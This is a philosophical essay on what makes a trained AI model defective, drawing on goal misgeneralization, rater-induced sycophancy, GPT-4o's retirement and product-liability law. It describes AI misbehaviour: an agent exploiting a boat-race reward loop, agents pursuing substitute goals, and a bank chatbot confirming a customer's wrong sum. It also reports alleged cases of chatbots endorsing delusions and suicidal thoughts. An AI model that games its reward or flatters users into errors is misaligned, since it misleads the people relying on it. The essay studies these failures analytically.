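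The agents still avoided the enemies and jumped the gaps, but they often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished this from a failure of ability, such as dying on the way. They called it goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a goal other than the intended one. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels made the problem much rarer.

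We would naturally say that the agents failed. Now suppose the designers had wanted a character that runs to the end of each level, and had awarded 10 points for getting there. The coin was at the end of every training level, so the points would have come at practically the same moments, and training would have changed the weights in the same way and produced the same agent. In the test, that agent would have been a success even though it ignored the coin. The levels, moves and points are the same in both cases, so they can't be what makes the agent a failure in one of them.

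A selected-effect theorist could answer that the two stories have different histories. In the real experiment, touching the coin caused the points, and reaching the end never caused any. Sober's toy depends on the same kind of difference, which is a good reason to say that the real agent was for getting the coin. But touching the coin earned points only because somebody had written a rule that rewarded it. If we include that rule in the history, the history supplies a standard that people chose.

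This answer also makes every reward rule correct by definition. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average and didn't finish the race. The agent was excellent by the rule used to train it. OpenAI described the reward function as faulty, which makes sense only if the company had wanted something that the rule did not express.

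Later experiments suggest that the sensitivity to starting weights seen in the tomato model is not limited to toy examples. Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents to find an object in a maze, then made them choose between an object of the same colour and one of the same shape. The agents tended to go by colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version and tested them on over 10 million episodes. They traced the preference to agents detecting the object through one colour channel of the image, and called the choice of channel arbitrary. Changing only the random seed and retraining could alter what the agents preferred.

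Such an agent may also have more than one goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the target was a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner during training. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location in a network trained this way. They could partly steer the agent to other places by altering these channels. Yet the same agent often went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on the situation, so it had not simply learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese.

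*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) reports some success at avoiding the problem in small grid worlds by concentrating training on levels where an agent did much worse than it could have. These tend to be the levels where pursuing the substitute goal leads to different behavior from pursuing the intended one. The method still needs a reward that distinguishes the two goals, so someone must already have decided which one is intended.

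### What the ratings selected

The bank's model combines the problems in the coin and boat examples. Most people who ask a chatbot to confirm a figure are probably right about it, and agreeing with them then means giving the correct answer. As with the coin and the end of the level, those cases can't show whether training selected agreement or correctness, but cases where the person was wrong can.

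Suppose the lab used 1,000 comparisons between an answer that agreed with the user and one that didn't. In 900 of them the user was right, and the raters preferred the agreeing answer. In the other 100 the user was wrong, and the raters preferred the agreeing answer 60 times and the correction 40 times. A model that always answered correctly would match the raters' choice in 940 comparisons, and one that always agreed would match it in 960. Training would therefore push slightly towards agreement, entirely because of the 100 cases where the user was wrong.

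Given this record, the case for assigning a function is stronger for the internal states that track the customer's beliefs than for those that track compound interest. When the customer typed 1,110 euros and the model told her she was right, the belief-tracking states did what had earned high ratings. So if the ratings alone set the standard, the reply was not a malfunction. By the same standard, a model that corrected her would be at fault, which is hard to accept in a product that explains savings accounts.

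Pretraining also shaped the model, by selecting for likely continuations, and the raters did prefer the correction in 40 of the 100 cases that distinguished the two. Garson accepts that different processes can give one trait conflicting functions. An antibody, for example, might have an evolved function of attacking foreign particles and another, acquired during life, of attacking healthy tissue. The model may likewise have one function of agreeing with the customer and another of giving her the right figure. If so, its reply succeeded at the first and failed at the second, and the training record does not show which one the bank was entitled to rely on.

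## Do the purposes of deployers and users set the standard for a model?

The ratings pushed the model slightly towards agreeing with customers, but the bank bought it to explain savings accounts. For the bank, the natural standard is whether the model does that job. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, builds a theory on this idea. An AI system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is one of the chatbot's functions, even if its training objective was to predict the next word.

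This view easily handles the model whose weights came about by chance. The bank would be using the model to explain accounts, so even without a training history it would have a deployment function and could fail to perform it.

### Parts that nobody designed

Nobody chose the parts of a trained model the way an engineer chooses a kettle's heating element. According to the conference paper, Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque neural networks therefore have no functions derived from intentions. To give a component such a function, engineers would need beliefs about how it works, which they don't have.

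The ICE theory helps show why this argument has force. Suppose that a group of weights in the bank's model multiplies balances by interest rates. Under the theory, a person can ascribe that function to the group only if they believe that it can multiply. If nobody knows that the group exists, nobody has that belief. The engineers do have beliefs about what the whole model can do, so the argument does not apply to the function of the model as a whole.

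The conference paper replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates make it survive. So the paper holds that forming plates is the minerals' function. In general, a component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F, even if nobody knows that the component exists.

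I think this answers Hurshman's argument, since people can want a result without knowing what produces it. But the example doesn't favour deployment functions over a history of copying. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because their harbour walls lasted, the minerals' effect also helps to explain why they made more of the concrete. The two theories have different implications for the first harbour wall, which had a purpose but no such history.

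The definition has trouble explaining how a part can malfunction. The conference paper distinguishes its account from causal-role theories like Cummins's by pointing out that the whole system is *supposed* to do something, so a component that doesn't make its "characteristic contribution" is malfunctioning. But under the definition, only components that contribute have functions. If the minerals in one batch never form plates, they contribute nothing to its durability, so they seem to have no function to fail at.

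The word "characteristic" helps if there is something to compare the failure with. We can compare a bad batch of concrete with other batches, but copies of a model all have the same weights, so we would have to compare the model's performance on different questions. If the group of weights that calculates interest usually helps the model answer correctly but fails on the customer's question, we can say that those weights malfunctioned. If no part of the model ever learned to calculate interest, no part has malfunctioned, although the model as a whole still fails at its job.

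### What interpretability researchers look for

Interpretability researchers examine a model's weights and internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. According to the conference paper, deployment functions suit this work better than functions based on training history. Researchers typically want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build more useful models, so they need to know how a component contributes to the tasks people use the model for now. That contribution may differ from the role training gave the component.

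*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives this claim some support. It treats identifying the functional role of components as a step in reverse engineering a network, and one of its open problems is how to compute which components matter for "some downstream metric". A researcher has to choose that metric, and the choice affects which components she finds important, since a component that matters for arithmetic may not matter for rhyme.

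The two theories lead to opposite verdicts on some parts of the bank's model. On the training record, the case for a function was stronger for the internal states that track the customer's beliefs than for those that track compound interest. If the model is for explaining accounts, the states that track interest have a clear function. The belief-tracking states may still help the model understand the question, but they interfere when they pull its answer towards 1,110 euros. An engineer hired to repair the model would surely take this second view.

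She would still want to know how the model was trained, because that would help her guess where else it agrees with mistakes. Anyone trying to predict when a game-playing agent will run past a coin should also know where the coin was during training. So training history can be essential to explaining a failure even if it doesn't determine what counts as one.

Finding out what a component does is also harder than the concrete example may suggest. Researchers often switch off a component and watch what changes, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that the same result can fit several accounts of the component's role. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, while permanent damage to it disrupts singing only for a while. The temporary silencing also upsets circuits further along, so its effect exaggerates the region's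 own contribution. In language models, removing a component can instead understate its contribution. When researchers remove attention heads, which carry information between words, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. The paper recommends stating exactly what operation a component is thought to perform and testing predictions that rival accounts would not make.

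These difficulties make functions hard to discover, but the functions may still exist, just as the minerals had effects that the Romans didn't know about.

### One model with many purposes

The definition requires only one of the people who "design, deploy or use" a model to have the purpose, so a single user is enough. If the same rule applied to household objects, a cook who scrapes pans with a fork would give it the function of scraping pans, and the distinction between proper and accidental functions would disappear. This may cause few problems in a theory of what a model's internal states represent, which is the conference paper's aim, but it causes more in a theory of defects. If a swindler uses a model to write letters that trick pensioners, tricking pensioners becomes one of its functions, and refusing would count as a failure to perform that function.

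Deployers and users can also want incompatible things from the same conversation. Suppose the bank instructs its model to steer savers towards the account that pays the least interest, while a customer is using it to find the one that pays the most. A reply that recommends the lowest-paying account fulfils the bank's deployment function but not the customer's, and the definition doesn't rank the two.

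If we made every function relative to somebody's purpose, as Houkes and Vermaas make functions relative to use plans, we could not say whether a general-purpose model is defective. The reply would be a success for the bank and a failure for the customer. This view is consistent, but a general-purpose model has a vast number of users, some of whom want harsh criticism of their novels while others want encouragement, and we would get a separate verdict for each of them.

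Many conflicts between purposes disappear once we judge each deployed system separately, rather than the weights they share. The same weights might explain accounts for a bank and invent dialogue for a games studio. An invented interest rate is a fault in the bank's assistant but may be perfectly good dialogue in a game. The bank's assistant consists of the weights, the bank's instructions and anything else the bank has connected to them, and this larger system has a fairly narrow purpose.

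The standard is harder to identify for a chatbot that a company offers to the public for almost any use. The deployer's purpose is largely to serve users' purposes, so it needs some way to decide which ones to serve, such as the ranking of instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec. Users' purposes then count because the deployer has invited them, within limits it has set. This view is more plausible than letting every use count, and it excludes the swindler's purposes. But people constantly find uses that no deployer thought to invite or forbid.

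### How an odd use becomes part of the product

In 2024, Alessandro Buda and Giuseppe Primiero proposed the User Level theory, which they developed from the ICE theory partly to deal with such uses. As Buda and colleagues explain it, a specification collects the demands of everyone involved with a program, including designers, programmers, owners, policy makers and end users, and even other software. It doesn't simply govern the program from above. A program is pragmatically correct when all these demands converge.

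Buda and colleagues' first example is Tatsuo Horiuchi, who retired in 2000 and wanted to paint without paying for brushes or an expensive graphics program. He found he could draw shapes with the line tool in Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet program, and colour them with the bucket tool. The designers had neither planned for this nor ruled it out, so it was an *idiosyncratic* use. Such a use becomes *innovative* as more people take it up. Experts then develop new techniques for it, which Buda and colleagues call expert redesign. In the last stage, the original designers respond, as Excel's developers did by releasing better drawing tools and promoting the technique.

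In the same year, Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila who could not afford an internet connection, wrote a virus to steal passwords. It arrived as an attachment to an email with the subject "ILOVEYOU", sent itself to everyone in the victim's address book, and affected about a tenth of the computers on the internet. Other people produced more than 25 variants. This use also spread and attracted experts, but in this case the designers changed the software to block macros (small programs inside documents) that come from the internet.

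On the User Level theory, the painting differs from the virus in whether the designers accepted or excluded the use. Popularity can't distinguish them, since both caught on. Buda and colleagues say that an artifact displays a *pragmatic miscomputation* when an idiosyncratic use results in a functionality that the artifact allows but the specification explicitly disallows. A use is not an error merely because nobody foresaw it.

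This suits a general-purpose model well. Nobody could list its uses in advance, and a man who rehearses a wedding speech with it isn't making it malfunction. But the word "explicitly" makes the definition too narrow. No specification had excluded the virus when it first spread, so by this definition the computers that ran it could not have been miscomputing until the designers changed the rules. A better definition would treat some uses as forbidden even if nobody has written that down, though we would then need to explain who forbids them.

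Users also have less power under the theory than it may appear. Horiuchi could show that people wanted to paint in Excel, but Excel's developers decided whether to make painting part of the product.

For trained models, Buda and colleagues add two kinds of error. An *implementation miscomputation* occurs when some part of the system carries out the designer's intentions badly. An *instruction miscomputation* occurs when the output conflicts with the end user's instructions or "informational states", which presumably include what she knows and believes.

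They illustrate both with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. When they asked for a person holding a spoon or a fork, they got accurate, photorealistic pictures, but asking for a person holding a knife produced cartoon characters, including a tomato, holding wooden spoons. Adding "in the kitchen" made the pictures accurate and realistic again. They attribute the cartoons to automatic measures against violent or biased images, and say the cartoons fulfil neither the designer's intentions nor the user's instructions.

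The pictures clearly didn't follow the instructions. It is less clear whether they went against the designer's intentions, because somebody may have built the safeguard to keep knives out. We would have to know whether the safeguard was meant to stop an ordinary cook with a knife as well as a threatening figure.

In the bank example, if the model corrects the customer's sum, its output conflicts with what she believes. Taken literally, the definition of an instruction miscomputation therefore counts the correct answer as an error. Buda and colleagues can't have meant this, since they also want predictions to cohere with the knowledge of everyone else involved. But a theory that lets users help set the standard has to distinguish what they ask for from what they believe.

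### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, it had to decide how much its users' purposes should count. It had already withdrawn the model's flattering April 2025 update. On 6 and 7 August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 for its programming ability and lower rate of false statements, while many users complained that it did not behave like the model they had grown attached to. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and in October it promised a version of ChatGPT that could act more like GPT-4o for people who wanted that.

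GPT-4o's return was temporary. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and did so. Business and education customers could use it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Other companies' software could still reach it through OpenAI's API. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the final date for that access.

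OpenAI explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move important work, such as generating creative ideas, and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It said that this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendly style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers were, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. If the percentage covers all users, it is weak evidence of low demand, because many of them could not have chosen the model.

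The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after its retirement. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 a supporter called BlueBeba asked OpenAI to release the weights as a kind of archive, without the training data or methods. He compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. In November, some users objected in much the same way when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that they considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

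In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the original protest through 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, dated between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13 per cent described practical dependence on the model, for example in a creative business. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to it as a friend or companion, and 6 per cent did both.

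Many people also objected to losing the choice. Users' rights or consent came up in 27.7 per cent of the posts that mentioned this, against 14.9 per cent of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", the share was 51.6 per cent. Lai found no comparable link with expressions of grief or betrayal. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all taking part in a protest, so they are evidence of what the protesters cared about but very weak evidence about GPT-4o's users in general.

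### Does attachment make a trait a function?

The protesters had different kinds of complaints. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English reactions, one person says that GPT-5 struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself. Another says that losing GPT-4o feels like losing a companion. The first complaint is about how well GPT-5 does its job, but the second could be true even if GPT-5 did every job perfectly.

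When a kettle breaks, any other kettle that boils water can take over its function. Attachment often doesn't transfer this way. One user in Lai's study had named the model Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A successor with exactly the same manner might not have satisfied this user, who valued that particular model, and being a particular model isn't a function. A widower may similarly treasure his wife's cup, including its chip. The chip is not part of the cup's function, but that doesn't diminish his attachment.

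But people also used GPT-4o for comfort. Another user wrote that it calmed them when they felt down or depressed. By the conference paper's definition, calming this user was one of the model's functions, and its warm tone also had a function if it helped to calm them. The tone would have that function because of what it helped the user do, whether or not anyone loved it.

GPT-4o's history supports the same conclusion. OpenAI restored the model partly because subscribers liked its warmth, so the warmth was part of the reason it stayed in ChatGPT for about six more months. On Garson's theory, a thing can acquire a function by outlasting its rivals because of what it does. OpenAI's models are arguably rivals of this kind, since they compete for a place on the same menu.

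On the User Level theory, warmth took roughly the same path as painting in Excel. OpenAI saw that people wanted it and gave them a control for it. If somebody now turns the warmth up and gets curt answers, ChatGPT is failing at something OpenAI offers. GPT-5 had no such control when it launched in August 2025, so the same complaint would have been weaker then. OpenAI accepted the tone as part of its product but made no commitment to the model people associated with that tone.

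### What users want and what is good for them

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capabilities. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. If so, the model partly causes a user's wish to keep it, and the wish is poor evidence that keeping it would be good for her. The wish isn't evidence of harm either. Some of the protesters wrote that GPT-4o had helped them with anxiety, and others had lost a tool they worked with. A user who grieves for a model may also be right that its successor is worse at her work.

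A person's interest is what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. A thing usually doesn't have to serve its user's interest to perform its function. Cigarettes, for example, are bad for smokers, but a smoker whose packet turns out to contain no nicotine would be right to return it as faulty, even though it is better for her health than the usual kind.

Some purposes include the user's interest, though. People consult a financial adviser to find out what would be good for them, so an adviser who only flatters clients fails by the clients' own standard. If a woman asks a chatbot whether her plan to leave her job is sensible, and it praises a bad plan, the answer doesn't serve her purpose, even if she enjoys it. The praise would be fine if she only wanted to daydream about leaving.

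We therefore have to distinguish what a user would like to hear, what she is using the model to do, and what would be good for her. In a theory based on purposes, the standard comes from what she is using the model to do. What would be good for her counts when it is part of that purpose. What she would like to hear is often a poor guide to that purpose.

### The bank's verdict and the customer's

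The model failed by the bank's standard when it confirmed the customer's wrong figure, even though raters favoured agreement and a games studio uses the same weights to invent things. The customer enjoyed the conversation, but that counts in the model's favour only if the bank also deployed it to entertain her.

The customer wanted both an explanation and company. The reply failed as an explanation. If she typed her figure to have it checked, the reply also failed as a check, because the model might well have agreed with another wrong figure. It probably succeeded as company, at least until she sees her statement. She would have liked to hear that she was right, but presumably because she wanted her figure to be correct.

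So the bank and the customer can both fault the same reply. They would disagree if the bank replaced the model with one that always got the figures right but answered curtly. The bank would say it had repaired its assistant, but the customer would have lost something she used the old model for. By the conference paper's definition, the new model would be failing at one of its functions.

It would be strange for her to complain to the bank about that, because the bank had offered only to explain her account. She discovered for herself that the model could keep her company, much as the parent discovered that a hair dryer soothes a baby. But if the bank had advertised a friendly assistant that was always happy to chat, she could fairly object, and a model that couldn't hold a pleasant conversation would be defective however good its arithmetic was.

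## Whose expectations does the law use to decide that an AI product is defective?

Whether the customer can object to a curt assistant depends on what the bank led people to expect. Expectations also matter in product law. When a product injures someone, a judge can't conclude that it was defective for the user but fine for the maker, because somebody has to bear the cost of the injury. EU lawmakers and US courts have therefore had to choose a standard, and both give a large role to what people in general may expect.

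### The safety that a person is entitled to expect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 product liability directive and expressly includes software in its definition of "product". The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products released on that day under neither directive, because the old one covers only earlier products. A correction published in May 2026 fixed this.

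Under the Directive, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that EU or national law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including

- how the maker presents the product, with its design, technical features, labels and instructions;
- its reasonably foreseeable use;
- the effect of any ability to go on learning or acquire new features after its release;
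- the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to use with it;
- when it went on the market or, if the maker kept control of it, when it left that control;
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity;
- any recall or similar action by an authority or a company;
- the specific needs of the users it is intended for; and
- any failure to prevent damage, if preventing damage is the product's very purpose.

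The last item covers a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire. The alarm didn't start the fire, but it is defective because it failed to do its job. Most products aren't defective under the Directive just because they don't work. A kettle that never heats water is defective in the ordinary sense, but not under the Directive, because it is safe. In the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lawmakers explain that defectiveness depends on safety, not fitness for use, and that the expectations that count are those of the public at large, not those of a particular person.

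The Directive compensates people only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. So it doesn't compensate the bank's customer, who expects 7.50 euros too much. She would have to rely on her contract or on banking rules.

Suppose instead that a pharmacy deploys the same model under its own name to answer questions about medicines. A customer writes that a double dose must be safe for a bad headache, the model agrees, and she ends up in hospital. The lab could show that its raters preferred agreeable answers, and the pharmacy could show that it only wanted help with opening hours and prescriptions. Neither fact would settle the case, because people can be expected to ask a pharmacy's assistant about doses, and they are surely entitled to expect that it won't approve a harmful one. The pharmacy and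 the lab could both be liable, since the Directive covers makers of defective components as well as makers of finished products.

The customer has to prove that the assistant was defective, but she may not have to explain its weights. A court presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. It also presumes one if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

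Two of the Directive's exemptions are especially relevant to trained models. A maker normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product's release, but not if it came from a software update within the maker's control. If these rules had applied and OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 had injured someone, the company could not have escaped liability by arguing that the earlier version was sound. The other exemption, which member states may remove, applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The product is still defective, but its maker doesn't have to pay. This exemption wouldn't help OpenAI much, because a tester could discover the model's tendency to agree by suggesting wrong answers to it.

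### The purpose that the provider states

The maker's purpose has a larger role in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which regulates how companies develop, sell and use AI systems but doesn't deal with compensation. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. This is close to an intentionalist theory, except that private intentions don't count. If the lab's managers secretly wanted a flattering model, flattery still isn't part of its intended purpose. Houkes and Vermaas reached a similar result by counting only the plans that designers communicate.

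The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. A comparable misuse of a hair dryer would be using it in the shower. Providers of high-risk systems must consider the dangers of such misuse, so they can't avoid responsibility for a likely use by leaving it out of the manual.

General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they have no single intended purpose. The first draft of the Act did not cover them, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the law. Lawmakers added them as generative AI spread. The Act defines these models by their ability to competently perform many distinct tasks, and it gives their developers duties that don't depend on any one use, such as keeping technical documentation.

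Whoever uses a system can give it a narrower purpose. According to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, anyone who changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes the provider of a high-risk system. In the article's example, someone at a company screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot, although Microsoft's policy forbids using it to filter job applications. The company might take on a provider's duties without realizing it. The law seems to let a deployer's use override the maker's stated purpose, at least for deciding who has to comply with the rules.

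### When every copy has the same fault

American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker was careful, so the standard is the maker's own design. The kettle with a loose wire has a manufacturing defect, but the Ford Pinto did not, because it was built as designed.

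Courts therefore use two other tests for designs, and states differ over which they prefer. Under the *consumer-expectations* test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility* test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and the plaintiff often has to show that the maker could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. California's Supreme Court accepted versions of both tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

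The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, relies on the first test in its case against OpenAI. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. One weakness of this test is that expectations can fall. If everyone learns that chatbots approve bad ideas, ordinary consumers will expect it, and a chatbot that does so may pass the test. The European wording is better in this respect, because people may be *entitled* to expect more than experience has taught them to.

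The risk-utility test avoids the problem by comparing the product with what the maker could have built instead. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* quotes a commentator, Feldman, who expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against what a fix would do to the product, and to consider whether the plaintiff used the product properly and whether warnings such as "AIs make mistakes" were sufficient. In the pharmacy case, suppose the lab could have stopped the model from approving harmful doses by rewarding only answers that a pharmacist had checked. If this would have had little downside beyond making the model somewhat less popular with raters, the design looks defective. The answer is less clear if the only effective fix would have made the model refuse every question about medicines, including the many it answers correctly.

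The test for manufacturing defects is hard to apply to a trained model because the model's "intended design" could mean either the weights that the lab released or a published account of how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. No faithful copy departs from the released weights, as Floridi and colleagues' argument about software implies, but every copy may depart from the published account. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) avoids the issue, since its listed claims include strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn, but not for a manufacturing defect.

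### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability, under which a maker can be liable without having been careless, applies only to products, and AI companies often argue that they provide a service. A federal judge in the Middle District of Florida addressed this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, mostly ones that imitated *Game of Thrones* characters.

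Products are traditionally tangible things, such as cars, water heaters and chairs. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and one had refused to do so for the text and pictures of *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida court had held that Lyft's app was a product in a case where the plaintiff said the app had distracted a driver and caused a crash. The judge in Garcia's case reasoned similarly that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions" within it.

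Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and did not let them exclude indecent content. She also objected to its humanlike manner, which included stuttering to convey nervousness. The judge had to assume her allegations were true at that stage. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no trial established whether the app was defective.

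The complaint about the stuttering is the most revealing for a theory of function. According to Garcia, the company gave its characters these mannerisms on purpose. By the makers' standard, a character that stuttered convincingly was working well, but the judge allowed Garcia to argue that the stuttering was a defect. A maker therefore can't defeat such a claim just by showing that the product works as intended.

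An app is harder to separate from its expressions when the complaint is about what a model tends to say. An age check is separate software that a company can add or leave out, but a model's tendency to agree is in the same weights that produce every sentence. If the pharmacy's customer objects only to the sentence that approved her dose, she seems to be complaining about an expression. But if she objects that training made the model likely to approve whatever customers suggest, she is complaining about a design. The second description seems more accurate, since the lab could have changed the tendency without knowing about her question.

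California courts may have to decide a question of this kind. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and they blame its "sycophantic design", among other things. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, and that label was still in dispute in May, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

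*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits on 14 October and expect them to join the coordinated cases. Eight state attorneys general announced suits the same day. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and they also object that it called ChatGPT trustworthy and reliable. The states' claims also concern expectations, but ones that the company itself encouraged.

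A plaintiff can also win without showing that the thing at issue is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the court had declined to extend product liability to social media. Negligence is a failing of the people who made the thing, so a finding of negligence doesn't require the court to say what standard the thing itself failed to meet.

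Legislators could settle the classification themselves. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, describes a bill that would classify chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in mid-November.

### What public expectation can't settle

Public expectation differs from every standard that the theories of function offered. Garcia's case shows how it can differ from the maker's purpose. It also differs from a particular user's purposes, because someone who expects a chatbot never to make a mistake expects more than the public is entitled to. It goes further than De Ridder's appeal to what competent designers say, since people may be entitled to safety that no designer promised.

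What people are entitled to expect of a product depends on what it is for. A toy knife that cuts a child is defective, but an equally sharp kitchen knife that cuts a careless cook is not, because kitchen knives are for cutting. A court can take the function of either knife for granted. People disagree about what a general-purpose chatbot is for, so a court that decides what they are entitled to expect from one will be partly creating that expectation.

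The law also sets boundaries for reasons that have nothing to do with function. Courts have to decide who bears a loss, at a tolerable cost and within a reasonable time. Under the Directive, a claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, even though a ladder sold with a cracked rung is still defective then. If New Jersey passes its bill, chatbots will become products there without any change in how they work or what people use them for.

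## Could a trained model have a standard of its own?

A new law, a revision of the developer's published aims, or a new job at a bank can change whether a chatbot counts as defective, even if the chatbot itself stays the same. A diseased tree, by contrast, is in bad shape whether or not anyone wants fruit, timber or shade from it, so the standard it falls short of seems to be its own. Many philosophers therefore credit organisms with intrinsic purposiveness, which means having ends of their own rather than ends that others set for them.

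A house also has a standard that comes with being a house, as Korsgaard argues, but people build houses because they need shelter. If a trained model had ends of its own, it could achieve them or fall short of them whether or not its makers and users were satisfied with it.

### The watch and the tree

In 1790, Kant drew the classic contrast between a watch and an organism. Each part of a watch is there for the sake of the others. The spring drives the wheels and the wheels move the hands, but no wheel produces another. A watchmaker with an idea of the whole made them all, and if one breaks, the watch can't grow a replacement. A tree, however, makes its own wood and leaves out of what it takes in. The leaves keep the branches alive, the branches support new leaves, and the tree's seeds grow into more trees. Kant called such a thing a natural end, meaning that it is "cause and effect of itself".

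Kant saw a difficulty in this. We normally call something an end because somebody produced it according to an idea, and natural because nobody did. He answered that we have to think of organisms as if they had purposes in order to study them, without claiming to know that any purpose produced them. So he gives less support than one might expect to the view that trees really have ends of their own.

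A trained model is an awkward case for Kant's contrast because it also lacks a watchmaker of the usual sort. Nobody started with an idea of how its billions of weights would fit together, and nobody wrote its character. The lab in the bank example published an aim and collected ratings, but no one designed the particular mix of courtesy, caution and agreeableness that customers meet. The weights even influenced one another's values to some extent, as the shape and colour weights did in the tomato model.

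But neither weight made the other. A separate program calculated both, and they stopped changing when it stopped. If a disk fault corrupts some of a model's weights, the rest can't restore them, and a technician has to load a fresh copy. So the model fails Kant's test as clearly as the watch does. Having no designer doesn't help it pass, since the sawdust on a workshop floor has no designer either.

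### Flames, hearts and servers

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) try to explain how organisms can have standards of their own without Kant's "as if". They begin with things like a candle flame. The flame's heat vaporizes wax and draws in fresh air, and the wax and air keep the flame burning. The flame thus helps maintain the conditions for its own existence, and it would go out if it stopped. Mossio and colleagues argue that such a loop determines what the system is supposed to do, without anyone having to choose it.

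They deny that the parts of a flame have functions, because the parts all contribute in the same way. On their account, a part of a system has a function if and only if

1. the part contributes to maintaining the system's organization,
2. that organization helps to produce and maintain the part, and
3. the system produces different structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

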